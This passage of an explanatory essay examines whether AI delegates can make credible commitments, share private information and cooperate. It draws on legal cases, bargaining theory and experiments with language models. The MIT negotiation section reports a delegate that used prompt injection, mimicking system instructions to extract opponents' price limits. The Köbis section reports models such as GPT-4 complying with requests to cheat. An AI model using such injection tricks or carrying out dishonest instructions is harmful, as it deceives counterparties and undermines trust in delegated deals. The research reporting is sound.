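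A mandate shows what a principal authorised when signing it, but the delegate may not obey it. The principal could also sign a second, secret mandate with different instructions, a problem Katz identified with contracts between firms and their managers. An attestation that covers both the mandate and the delegate could close this gap. Mandates can also reveal private information, such as the most a buyer's delegate may pay.

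American law has long accepted contracts between machines. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, provides that electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. A company also can't easily avoid responsibility for its software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

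The law is less settled when a delegate makes a deal its principal would never have wanted. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held that this broke its contract with the trader who had profited. To decide whether the trader had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, because the program could only do what he had set it to do. That reasoning is harder to apply to a language model, whose choices nobody wrote in advance.

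Under legal liability, B can still break its word, but it may have to pay damages. Suppose B defects while A cooperates, and a court would order B to pay A the 3 that A lost. If A has a probability q of winning and collecting the money, B expects 5 − 3q from defecting, which is less than the 3 it gets from cooperating only if q is above two thirds. A's chances depend on whether it can identify B, prove what the delegates agreed, and find a court willing to hear the case. The American Arbitration Association's *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* similarly argues that delegates able to pay each other also need reliable ways to establish identity, record agreements and settle disputes.

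### What the oil firms could verify today

With current technology, A and B could write a short program that sets the pumping rate on each lease and have their delegates check it. A cloud company could run the program on attested hardware, and each firm could put down a deposit that it loses if an independent meter shows that it overpumped. A would then have good reason to believe B's commitment, if it trusts the cloud company, the meter and whoever holds the deposits.

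A could also verify, on similar terms, that B's negotiator is a particular language model with particular instructions, but not that the model will keep a promise in a situation nobody has tested. So the most ambitious versions of the case from commitment, in which delegates inspect each other's reasoning and trust what they find, aren't yet possible. The commitments that can be checked today mostly involve money and simple rules. People could make these without delegates by hiring a programmer and an escrow agent. For now, the main advantage of delegates is that they could write and check such arrangements cheaply enough for ordinary deals.

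## Can delegates share private information without being exploited?

If the two oil firms could verify every promise about pumping, they would still have to agree on what each lease is worth, and each would know things about its own lease that the other didn't. Private information can block a good deal even when two people are bargaining over a single item with a neutral mediator's help.

Say a seller would accept as little as $60 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $100. Each tells a mediator their figure in confidence, and the mediator sets the price midway between the two. If both are honest, the price is $80 and each gains $20. But a buyer who claims a maximum of $70 pays only $65 and gains $35. The seller has a similar incentive to overstate her minimum. If she claims $75 while the buyer claims $70, no price satisfies both claims, so there is no sale and they lose the $40 they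 could have gained between them.

### A loss that skill can't remove

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no set of trading rules can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values an item more than the seller does, unless an outsider puts in money or one side expects to lose by taking part. They assumed that each side knows its own value for the item but only the likely range of the other's, and that the ranges overlap, so a worthwhile deal is possible but not certain.

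In the standard example, the buyer's and seller's values are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A buyer with value v can gain from trading with any seller whose value is lower. If he makes all those trades, the joint gain averages v²/2 across all sellers. Averaged over all buyers as well, it is 1/6, the most the two sides could expect to gain.

A buyer with a value of 0.81 could pretend that it was 0.80. He would trade as often as a real 0.80 buyer, on the same terms, and gain an extra 0.01 each time. To keep him honest, the rules must let him earn at least that much more than the 0.80 buyer when he reports his true value. So a buyer's expected earnings have to rise with his value, at a rate equal to his chance of trading. If every worthwhile trade happens, that chance is v for a buyer with value v, and adding up the increases from 0 gives v²/2, which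 is all the joint gains expected from his trades. By the same reasoning, an honest seller must also earn all the joint gains from his trades. The rules would have to pay each side 1/6 on average, or 1/3 in total, but the trades create only 1/6.

The rules can pay out less if the parties trade less often. The best possible procedure lets them trade only when the buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's. A buyer with value v above 1/4 then trades with probability v − 1/4 and has to earn (v − 1/4)²/2, which averages 9/128 across all buyers. The two sides together need 9/64, and the trades create exactly that much. This is about 84 percent of the 1/6 they would gain on average if every worthwhile deal went through. The seven in 16 worthwhile deals that fail are the ones with the least to gain.

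The mediator's midpoint rule can reach this limit if both sides misreport in the best way. With values between $0 and $100, the buyer claims two thirds of his true maximum plus $8.33, and the seller claims two thirds of her true minimum plus $25. Each formula is the best reply to the other. If his maximum is $90 and her minimum is $70, he claims $68.33 and she claims $71.67, so they lose a deal worth $20 although neither has made a mistake.

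More skilled delegates can't escape this, because the theorem covers every possible procedure. Skill can even make agreement less likely. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) cites a 2017 experiment in which a program that had learned to negotiate by trial and error failed to reach agreement with people more often than a program that imitated people.

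The loss may be small, however. Larsen attributed only a fraction of the losses from failed negotiations in the used-car trade to private information itself. The theorem also doesn't apply if the ranges of buyers' and sellers' values don't overlap. If every seller would accept $40 and every buyer would pay $60, a fixed price of $50 always works.

### When one side can prove what it knows

The theorem assumes that either side can lie and get away with it. If the mediator could check both figures, the midpoint rule would set a price of $80 for the bicycle, and every worthwhile deal would happen.

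Not everyone would want the mediator to check their values, though. With values between $0 and $100, each side would earn $8.33 on average if the mediator checked, compared with $7.03 if both misreported. But a buyer whose maximum is $100 would earn $25 on average with checking and about $28 without it, because he gains the most from understating his value. Any buyer with a maximum above about $85 would rather keep it secret. People would therefore agree to checking more readily before they learned their own values, just as the oil firms found it easier to form units during exploration.

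A party that stays silent to keep information private sometimes reveals it anyway, through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose an oil lease is equally likely to be worth $10, $20, $30, $40 or $50 million, and its owner can prove the value. If all owners stayed silent, other firms would assume the average, $30 million, so owners of $40 and $50 million leases would do better to show their records. Other firms would then assume that a silent owner's lease was worth $20 million on average, so the owner of a $30 million lease would show its records too. The owner of a $20 million lease would follow for the same reason. Only the owner of a $10 million lease would have nothing to gain by showing its records, and other firms could infer the lease's value from its silence.

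Unravelling can stop partway. If proving a lease's value requires a $7 million test well, the owner of a $20 million lease would stay silent. Other firms would assume the lease was worth either $10 million or $20 million, or $15 million on average, so proving its value would add only $5 million. Unravelling can also stop if some firms really have no records, since silence would then look less suspicious.

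A bigger problem arises when the other side would use the information to take all the gains. Suppose a seller would accept $10 for an item, and a buyer's maximum is equally likely to be $60 or $100. If the buyer can't prove anything, the seller does best to charge $60, and a buyer with a maximum of $100 gains $40. If buyers can prove their maximum, those with a maximum of $60 might do so, since they would be no worse off. The seller would then conclude that anyone who stays silent has a maximum of $100 and charge them that, so no buyer would gain anything. Buyers might instead all stay silent, and the price would remain $60. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies games of this kind in general and finds that, in some equilibria, a party that can disclose evidence does worse than if it had none.

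### Disclosing only on conditions

Proving one fact can also reveal more than necessary. In an example that DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt from research on war, two countries dispute a territory. Country 1 offers a split, and if Country 2 rejects it, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors assessing its army would find out which.

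Suppose the territory is worth 100 and a war would cost each country 10. A strong Country 2 would win 70 percent of the time and expects 60 from fighting. A weak one would win 20 percent of the time and expects 10. If Country 1 thinks the chance that Country 2 is strong is only one in five, it does best to offer 10. It then keeps 90 if Country 2 is weak and expects 20 from a war if Country 2 is strong, for an average of 76. A strong Country 2 rejects the offer, and they fight. Country 2 could have shown its strength by letting the inspectors in, but Country 1 would then have offered only 60, which Country 2 expected from fighting anyway, and would have known where to launch a sneak attack.

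DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by letting each side make its disclosure conditional on the other's commitments. Country 2 could commit to admitting the inspectors only if Country 1 has committed not to exploit the weak point. Country 1 would also have to commit to giving Country 2 a share of 65 if Country 2's army turns out to be strong and 10 if it is weak. There would be no war, and Country 1 would average 79 instead of 76. A strong Country 2 would get 65 instead of 60, and a weak one would be no worse off.

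In one model, each player submits a device with two parts. The first determines which other players learn the player's private information, and the second chooses the player's action. Both can depend on the devices the other players submit. If everyone submits the agreed device, they all reveal their information and carry out the deal. If one player submits something else, the others share their information only among themselves and punish that player. They withhold the information because the punishment may not work on a player who has it.

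They prove that players with such devices can reach any achievable outcome in equilibrium, as long as each player expects at least as much from it as from being punished. This includes every fully efficient outcome, which Myerson and Satterthwaite showed to be unachievable when people can only make claims about their private information, not prove them. Conditional commitments alone wouldn't be enough. In an earlier version of the model by Françoise Forges, players could commit but couldn't prove their information, so every agreement still had to leave them with no reason to lie.

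The devices don't have to be identical. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend Oesterheld's simulation program so that it has a small chance ε of revealing its information unconditionally, and otherwise checks whether the other program would reveal its own and keep to the deal. A player who cheats can gain up to about 2 percent of the highest payoff in the game if ε is 0.01, and up to about 23 percent if it is 0.1.

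A program that lets another program read it may reveal private information before either has agreed to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that delegates could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other in full and report only what their commitments allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete everything inside. They describe their framework as an idealised standard that neither human institutions nor AI systems can meet today. Delegates from different developers might not understand each other's commitments.

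The model also assumes that nobody can reveal false information. That is reasonable for an army that inspectors can count, but less so for the lowest price a seller would accept for a bicycle. A seller who would accept $60 could write a minimum of $75 in her delegate's instructions. The delegate would honestly disclose a false figure, and the buyer could confirm only that it matched the instructions. The problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite described would then arise when the seller instructs her delegate.

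### Secrets that software can forget

An inventor has a different difficulty. An investor won't pay for an idea without knowing what it is, but an investor who has heard the idea no longer needs to pay for it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this paradox in 1962. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose letting two delegates discuss the idea inside a trusted execution environment, the protected area of a chip that can prove which code is running. The name plays on NDA, short for non-disclosure agreement. Their procedure has five steps:

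1. The inventor and the investor each decide whether to use the environment. If either refuses, the inventor reveals nothing.
2. The inventor gives the idea to her delegate, and the investor gives his delegate a budget.
3. Inside the environment, the inventor's delegate shows the idea to the investor's delegate, and the two bargain over a price.
4. Each delegate accepts the deal or leaves.
5. If both accept, the investor receives the idea and the inventor receives the money. If either leaves, or time runs out, the environment deletes everything.

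Suppose the idea is worth $100,000 with the investor's help and $40,000 if the inventor develops it alone. Without the environment, she keeps the idea to herself and the investor gets nothing. Using the environment creates joint gains of $60,000 for the delegates to divide. If they split the gains equally, the investor pays $70,000 for an idea worth $100,000 to him, and he and the inventor are each $30,000 better off.

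This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because only one side has a secret, and the other side's delegate can examine it directly. The model also assumes that both sides know what fraction of the idea's value the inventor could earn alone. Otherwise she would have a reason to exaggerate it.

The bargaining can also be one-sided. An investor who gives his delegate a budget of $45,000 might get the idea for that price, since $45,000 is more than the inventor could earn alone. Stephenson and colleagues think the inventor could respond by revealing less of the idea or by insisting on seeing the budget first.

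They also consider whether an inventor could use cryptography to prove that her idea has some property without revealing the idea itself, but the buyer would have to know which properties to ask about. In their example, a buyer who wants a forklift ends up with an elephant because he only received proof that the product could lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol. Sometimes the property itself is the secret. During the Second World War, for example, confirming that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes.

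#### How safe the hardware has to be

As described earlier, people with physical access to a server have extracted its keys and forged its proofs. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing an encrypted idea among several hardware providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. If each provider's breach has a chance p of coming to light, and exposure would cost C, the most valuable idea that the scheme can protect is worth

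k × C × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k.

The limit is $210 million if exposure would cost $10 million, three providers would have to collude, and p is 0.5. It falls to about $11 million if p is 0.1. An inventor whose idea is worth more than the limit could reveal only part of it. The limit is zero if breaches leave no trace, so the scheme depends on people noticing them. The chance that they will is hard to estimate for attacks nobody has thought of.

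The delegates don't have to be perfect. If the investor's delegate offers too little by mistake, the inventor's delegate can refuse, and if it offers too much, the budget limits the loss. In one example, the ideas are worth between 0 and 1 and the inventor receives 60 percent of the value. The investor still gains on average with errors as large as 0.6 if there is a budget, or 0.4 if there isn't. The example assumes random errors, but the other delegate might cause errors deliberately.

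#### Would delegates use it?

Deletion removes a rational inventor's reason to withhold information, but her delegate has to recognise that the environment is safe. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested this with ten language models, each acting for the seller of ten inventions. A buyer asked about the invention, and another model scored how much the seller's reply revealed, from 0 to 1. In some setups, the seller's model could call a tool that reported whether the environment had passed a check.

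| What the seller's model was working with | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| A statement that the environment was not secure | 0.30 |
| A statement that it was secure | 0.45 |
| The same statement, and a check that passed | 0.47 |
| The same statement, and a check that failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less after a failed security check. A successful check had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, GPT-5.2's barely changed, and GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell by about 71 percent. Even after a successful check, the models revealed less than half on average, although in theory they should have revealed everything. They also revealed more when given an unsupported statement that the environment was secure, so whoever wrote that statement could have misled them.

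No model ran in secure hardware, and the check was simulated. The scores measure disclosure, which may reflect habits of caution as well as beliefs about security. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, language models that could negotiate under these rules formed fewer and weaker alliances than those that negotiated normally. A developer might get better results by having ordinary software check the hardware and then telling the delegate how much to reveal.

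### What happened in 180,000 negotiations

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that tested how well delegates keep secrets when only their instructions protect the secrets. The 278 participants, who came from more than 40 countries and had widely varying experience of negotiation and AI, each wrote instructions for a negotiating delegate. They could practise first by having their delegates bargain over a used lamp. All the delegates ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, so differences in their results came mainly from the instructions.

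In the final round, each delegate negotiated with every other delegate twice in each of three settings: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Over the whole competition, 451 delegates took part in 180,098 negotiations. The researchers scored the delegates on how much they won for themselves, how much the two sides gained together, how satisfied the other delegate was, and how few messages they needed.

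The rental and job negotiations covered several issues at once, which gives the parties a reason to share their priorities. Suppose a landlord cares mostly about the length of the lease and a tenant mostly about the move-in date, and each gets 8 points for winning the issue they care about and 2 for winning the other. Each gets 5 points if they split both issues evenly, but 8 if the landlord gets the lease length they want and the tenant gets the move-in date they want.

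#### Warmth and aggression

The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each set of instructions for warmth (being friendly and understanding) and dominance (being assertive and forceful). Warm delegates won more points for themselves on average because they reached deals more often. Among the rental and job negotiations that ended in a deal, however, they won fewer points than cold delegates.

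Dominant delegates won more when they reached a deal, but their talks ran longer, and long talks were more likely to fail. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a delegate that was told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other delegates often walked away from it, so it won little. Another was told to build rapport like a therapist and then use everything it learned to get as much as it could. It did well at reaching deals, winning value and satisfying its counterparts.

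These are correlations, since the researchers didn't assign warmth at random, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways. Jared Curhan, an MIT professor who co-wrote the study, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will put up with rudeness.

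#### Delegates that gave away their secrets

One of the delegates that won the most for itself did so by tricking its opponents. It wrote messages that imitated instructions from the system running the negotiation, and used them to ask the other delegate for its planned offers, including the best it would make. This attack, known as prompt injection, works because many language models follow instructions wherever they appear in a conversation. The delegate then used the answers to reject any offer worse than what the other side would eventually accept.

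A person would probably have found the request strange and ignored it. The trick hurt the delegate's ranking for opponent satisfaction, which was in the bottom 12 percent of the competition. But the negotiations were all single encounters, so a delegate that cheated an opponent didn't have to negotiate with it again with a damaged reputation.

The competition's overall winner also relied on a technique specific to AI. Before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, it reasoned through its goals, limits and likely trade-offs, and it hid this reasoning from the other side. In the rental and job negotiations, it ranked first in points won, in the 99th percentile for joint gains, and second in opponent satisfaction. So a delegate can find good trades and still keep its limits private.

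GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models may be harder to fool. The competition also had no human negotiators, so it didn't test whether delegates keep secrets better than people. It showed that the errors Stephenson and colleagues treat as random can be caused deliberately. Such a trick might be harder to discover in their sealed environment, which doesn't release a transcript, so an investor whose delegate overpaid would see only the price.

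Principals can reduce the danger by not giving a delegate secrets that it doesn't need. For example, separate software could store a buyer's maximum price and answer only yes or no to an offer. A yes would have to be a final acceptance. Otherwise, the other side could find a maximum between $0 and $100 to within a dollar with only seven hypothetical questions, by halving the range each time.

### Which secrets delegates could share

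Delegates have the clearest advantage over people with information that the other side can judge by examining it, such as a formula, a design or a program. People can't reliably forget an invention after inspecting it, but a pair of delegates could if the hardware is secure, the investor's delegate can tell a good idea from a bad one, and neither delegate can trick the other.

Records are harder because somebody has to vouch for them. At Prentice, the oil firms disagreed about how porous the rock was. Delegates in a sealed environment could read both firms' drilling data and calculate each lease's share without showing either firm the other's data. That would help with honest differences in judgement, which were part of the problem. But a firm could leave out its bad wells or alter the measurements before the delegates saw them. Independent drilling records that listed every well would expose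 omissions, so leaving out a well would count against the firm, as in the unravelling argument.

Delegates could also share priorities, as in the rental negotiations, and they don't need special hardware for that. People can do this too, but they often don't prepare well enough to know their own priorities, let alone guess the other side's. Revealing priorities is less risky than revealing a price limit, although a landlord who learns how badly a tenant needs an early move-in date may charge more for it.

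Price limits are the hardest information to share. They exist mostly in people's heads, and a principal who would lie to the other side can lie to the delegate first. A delegate could estimate the price limit from its principal's accounts and past purchases if the principal agreed not to interfere, but the keenest buyers would have the most reason to refuse. Unless delegates can verify price limits, the limit on efficient trade that Myerson and Satterthwaite found applies to them as it does to people, and they can at best get closer to it.

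## Do people cooperate more when they act through machines?

Most tests so far have set delegates against other delegates. Judging whether delegates cooperate better than people also requires knowing what people do when they face the same problem themselves. Several research groups have studied this with the collective-risk dilemma, a game designed to model climate change.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of the game in which six players each start with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it holds less, there is a 90 percent chance that they all lose everything.

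Each player ends up with 20 if everyone gives 2 units a round, but can expect only 4 if nobody gives. A player who gives nothing while the other five give 20 each leaves the pool at 100, and also expects 4. So cooperation is already an equilibrium here, unlike in the oil game. But players are tempted to give a little less than their share and hope somebody else covers the difference.

### Choosing a delegate before the game

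When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. In 15 other groups, each person chose one of five simple programs to play all ten rounds. Three of the programs always gave the same amount (0, 2 or 4), one gave only if the other five players had together given 10 or less in the previous round, and one gave only if they had given 10 or more. Thirteen of the 15 groups reached the target. In another eight groups, each person set up their own program by choosing its opening contribution, a threshold, and what to give when the others' contributions were above, at or below that threshold. Seven of those groups reached the target.

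People tended to choose helpful programs. More people than a model of direct play predicted picked the program that always gave 4 or the one that rewarded giving, and fewer picked the one that gave nothing. Of those who set up their own program, 31 percent had it give 2 every time, and 41 percent had it give more when the others gave less.

The evidence is weak, however. If delegation made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in six. Payoffs were also more unequal among people who delegated, and most said they would rather play for themselves next time.

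*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger follow-up with 460 people in groups of four, each group with a target of 80 units. A group that missed the target had a 50 percent risk of losing everything, so a group that gave nothing could expect to earn as much as one that gave exactly enough. Some groups could give 0, 2 or 4 units a round, and others could give any whole number from 0 to 4. After the first game, the researchers announced a surprise second one, and those who had delegated could reprogram their delegates.

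This time delegation didn't help groups reach the target. In the first game, 42 of the 71 groups with delegates succeeded (59 percent), compared with 37 of the 44 groups that played directly (84 percent). The difference came from the groups with five options, where 91 percent of the groups that played directly succeeded and about half of the groups with delegates did. With three options, the success rates were about the same, although the delegates gave more in total.

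The delegates failed mostly because they could not adjust their contributions precisely to the target. People playing directly can see that their pool is 6 units short and add them. The delegates reacted to what the others had given in the previous round, and could change strategy only once, when the pool reached an amount their principals had chosen in advance. In the groups with three options, delegates put in an average of 92 units in the first game, 12 more than necessary. After reprogramming, they averaged 80, but when the average only equals the target, many groups still fall short.

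People corrected their delegates in the second game. Those whose group had failed gave more, and those whose group had succeeded gave less. By contrast, direct players whose group had failed gave much less than those whose group had succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues conclude that delegation could help sustain cooperation over many rounds of a problem. But only seven of the direct groups had failed, and even in the second game the direct players with five options did much better than the delegates.

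### Why deciding in advance might help

Someone who programs a delegate has to decide what to do before anyone else has behaved badly. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe this as a commitment device. A player whose delegate is programmed to give 2 every round can't stop in round six because another player has stopped giving, or give in to the temptation to let the others pay. Terrucha and colleagues add that people may plan in a "cold" state of mind and react in a "hot" one. Their participants could also see how the others had programmed their delegates, so they may have interpreted a low contribution as a mistake rather than a betrayal.

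De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) found a similar effect in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*. In a social dilemma involving self-driving cars, people cooperated more when they programmed their cars than when they drove themselves. The researchers think this is because short-term selfish rewards stand out less to people writing a program. In the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, Gratch says they had expected the opposite, because earlier work on human intermediaries suggested that people become more selfish when they act through a representative.

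It's less clear that a machine is needed. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe another experiment by de Melo in which people treated others more fairly when they programmed a machine, and also when the researchers asked them to write down in advance what they would do in every situation. If the benefit comes from planning ahead, two oil firms could get it by having their managers sign a detailed plan that they can't change later.

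The effect may also depend on the task. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite studies of negotiation and trading in which people designed programs that behaved more selfishly than people usually do in person. Negotiation and trading are closer to what delegates would do in a market than playing a game in which everyone wants to reach the same target.

### Asking a machine to cheat

Delegation also puts some distance between people and what is done for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects honesty. Each participant saw ten die rolls in private and reported them, earning 1 cent for a reported 1, 2 cents for a 2, and so on. An honest person would earn about 35 cents on average, and someone who always reported a 6 would earn 60.

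Some people reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. The researchers varied how people instructed the machine.

| How people made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

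Köbis and colleagues think this happens because most people don't want to see themselves as liars. To cheat by writing rules, people have to spell out the lie, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6". With the dial, they can ask for profit without saying how to get it. The last figure may overstate the intention to cheat, because the researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. But the main findings held when they analysed the reported rolls instead, and the results were similar in a second study where people could choose whether to delegate.

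This may be why delegation seemed to help cooperation but hurt honesty. In the collective-risk games, people had to choose a rule for what their delegate would contribute, so nobody could be selfish without choosing a selfish rule. Someone who tells a language model to "get the best price you can" is more like the people with the dial. These experiments don't show how much people would cooperate if they gave their delegates only a goal.

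In a further study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine. The writers said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for machines and those for people. When the instructions asked for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by complying. But GPT-4 nearly always complied, and GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were also much more likely to cheat than people were. Explicitly banning cheating in the task reduced the models' cheating but usually didn't eliminate it.

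These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. Reporting die rolls for a few cents is also very different from selling a house, although Köbis and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment on tax evasion. If the pattern carries over to bargaining, a human broker might resist a seller's request to overstate her minimum price, but an AI delegate probably would not.

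### People and AI systems in the same market

One of the closest comparisons between people and AI systems comes from a trading game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* by Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025). Three players each start with ten chips of each colour. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for each of the other colours. In each of nine turns, one player offers chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two accept or decline.

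Suppose a red chip is worth 80 cents to A and 30 cents to B, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to both. If A gives B six green chips for five red ones, A gains $1.00 and B gains $1.50. Neither knows what the chips are worth to the other, so they have to guess which trades would benefit both.

The researchers had 216 people play for real money, then gave groups of AI players the same chips and values. They tested two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a program written for the game, which they call a Bayesian agent. The agent starts by treating every possible set of values for the other players as equally likely. Whenever another player accepts or refuses a trade, it rules out the values that don't fit that choice. It proposes the trade with the best combination of profit and chance of acceptance.

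The Bayesian agents gained the most in every version of the game. In the simplest version, which had two colours, they achieved 74 percent of the gains that a planner who knew everyone's values could have achieved. GPT-4o did about as well as people, and Gemini did worse. Prompting the language models to generate several offers and choose between them made no significant difference. The Bayesian agents' lead grew as the researchers added colours, apparently because people and language models found the larger game harder.

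People and GPT-4o achieved similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, which suggests a concern for fairness. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and many of their offers would have left them worse off. Other players accepted most of these offers. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, so their offers often failed, but the ones that succeeded were worth more.

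By the standard set out at the start, which compares people and delegates in the same situation with the same remedies, the specialised software did better than people and the language models at best matched them. But each kind of player met only its own kind. The Bayesian agents assume others will accept any trade that profits them, while people who care about fairness might turn down a lopsided offer. The two language models date from 2024. Qian and colleagues also tried two newer but smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, which failed to make even basic profitable trades. They didn't test newer full-size models.

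### Language models in the collective-risk game

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models from 2025 and 2026 in the six-player collective-risk game with a target of 120. They varied the chance of losing everything from 0 to 100 percent.

The group earns most by giving nothing when the risk is below 50 percent and exactly 120 units when it is higher. At a risk of 10 percent, members of a group that gives nothing keep an average of 36 units each, compared with 20 in a group that meets the target. Members of a group that always made the better choice would earn an average of 25.5 units each across all the risk levels. The table shows the results when six copies of the same model played together.

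| Model | Given per player when there was no risk | Games that reached the target | Average earnings per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Gemini looks more cooperative than people. Its groups always reached the target, while human groups facing a 90 percent risk reached it only half the time in the original experiment with these rules, and two thirds of the time in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and colleagues. But Gemini also paid its full share when there was nothing to lose. Human groups in the original experiment never reached the target when the risk was 10 percent, which suggests they took the risk into account.

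Four of the five models gave roughly the same amount whatever the risk, as long as there was some. Strong fear of losing everything could explain this, but not giving when the risk is zero. Three of the models could mostly identify which choice paid better at a given risk, but went on giving as before. When the researchers told the models that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini gave almost nothing at zero risk but still gave about 20 units at 10 percent risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and its fair share at high risk.

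One model that gave too little could also make a mixed group fail. Qwen usually gave 2 units a round and then nothing in the last round. When one copy of Qwen joined five copies of Gemini, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, because Gemini gave exactly enough, with nothing extra to cover Qwen's shortfall. When one copy of Grok, which gave far too much, joined five copies of Qwen, the group reached the target in most games.

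Huynh and colleagues also simulated populations in which models that earn more become more common. When the whole population was one group of six, Qwen did best, because the player who gives least always has higher expected earnings than the rest of its group. In populations of 30 with randomly mixed groups, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk. In these larger populations, a model that causes its own group to fail can still earn more than its five partners, but it also competes with models in groups that succeeded.

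The researchers chose models that a company might run in large numbers, and tested Qwen and Grok in versions that don't reason at length before answering. The developers' strongest models might do better. The comparison with people is also rough, because the human results come from separate experiments with real money.

### How people treat machines

Delegates will often deal with people acting for themselves. People tend to cooperate less with machines than with each other, which researchers call the machine penalty. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* cites experiments in which people lied and cheated more when they believed they were dealing with a machine, and cooperated less with machines in Prisoner's Dilemmas. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, de Melo and Terada (2019) attribute this to people sorting others into "us" and "them". The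 gap narrowed when a machine had a virtual face of the participant's own ethnicity, or showed emotions such as joy after both sides cooperated.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues also tested mixed groups of three people and three delegates that had done well earlier. Eleven of 16 groups reached the target, about the same share as all-human groups. In the groups that failed, 80 percent of the people thought humans had given more than the delegates, although the delegates had given very slightly more. Participants mostly couldn't tell which players were machines, so they seem to have blamed machines in general.

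*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the penalty depends on how the machine behaves. In the study, 1,152 participants, mostly university students in China, played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages with that partner before choosing. Some participants played with other people and some with GPT-4, which the researchers told to be selfish, cooperative or fair. The fair version considered both sides' results but gave slightly more weight to its own.

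Participants cooperated with the fair version about as often as with other people, even when they knew it was a machine. They cooperated less with both the selfish version and the cooperative one, even though the cooperative one never broke a promise. Beliefs may explain part of this, since participants who met the fair version expected others to cooperate with it, while those who met the cooperative version were split between cooperating in return and exploiting it.

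The fair version sometimes broke its promises, mostly to avoid the risk of ending up with less than its partner. Across all versions, people cooperated most with machines that broke promises occasionally. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that breaking promises makes people cooperate more. Partners also changed every round, so nobody could punish a machine for breaking a promise.

The published version, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), reports the same main results when participants weren't told whether their partner was human. GPT-4 dates from 2023. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also acted out the three roles as instructed in simulations, but they didn't play with people. Participants also played against machines that weren't acting for anyone, and people might treat a machine differently if a person would bear the loss.

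Still, the fair version must have earned more than the cooperative one, because its partners cooperated more often and it sometimes took advantage of them. So in dealings with people, principals would gain more from delegates that cooperate conditionally than from delegates that always cooperate.

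## Does the delegate pursue what its principal wants?

In most experiments so far, researchers told each delegate exactly what to maximise, such as points or profit. A delegate in a real market has to find out what its principal wants and then act on it. An agreement between two delegates is sure to benefit both principals only if both delegates do this well.

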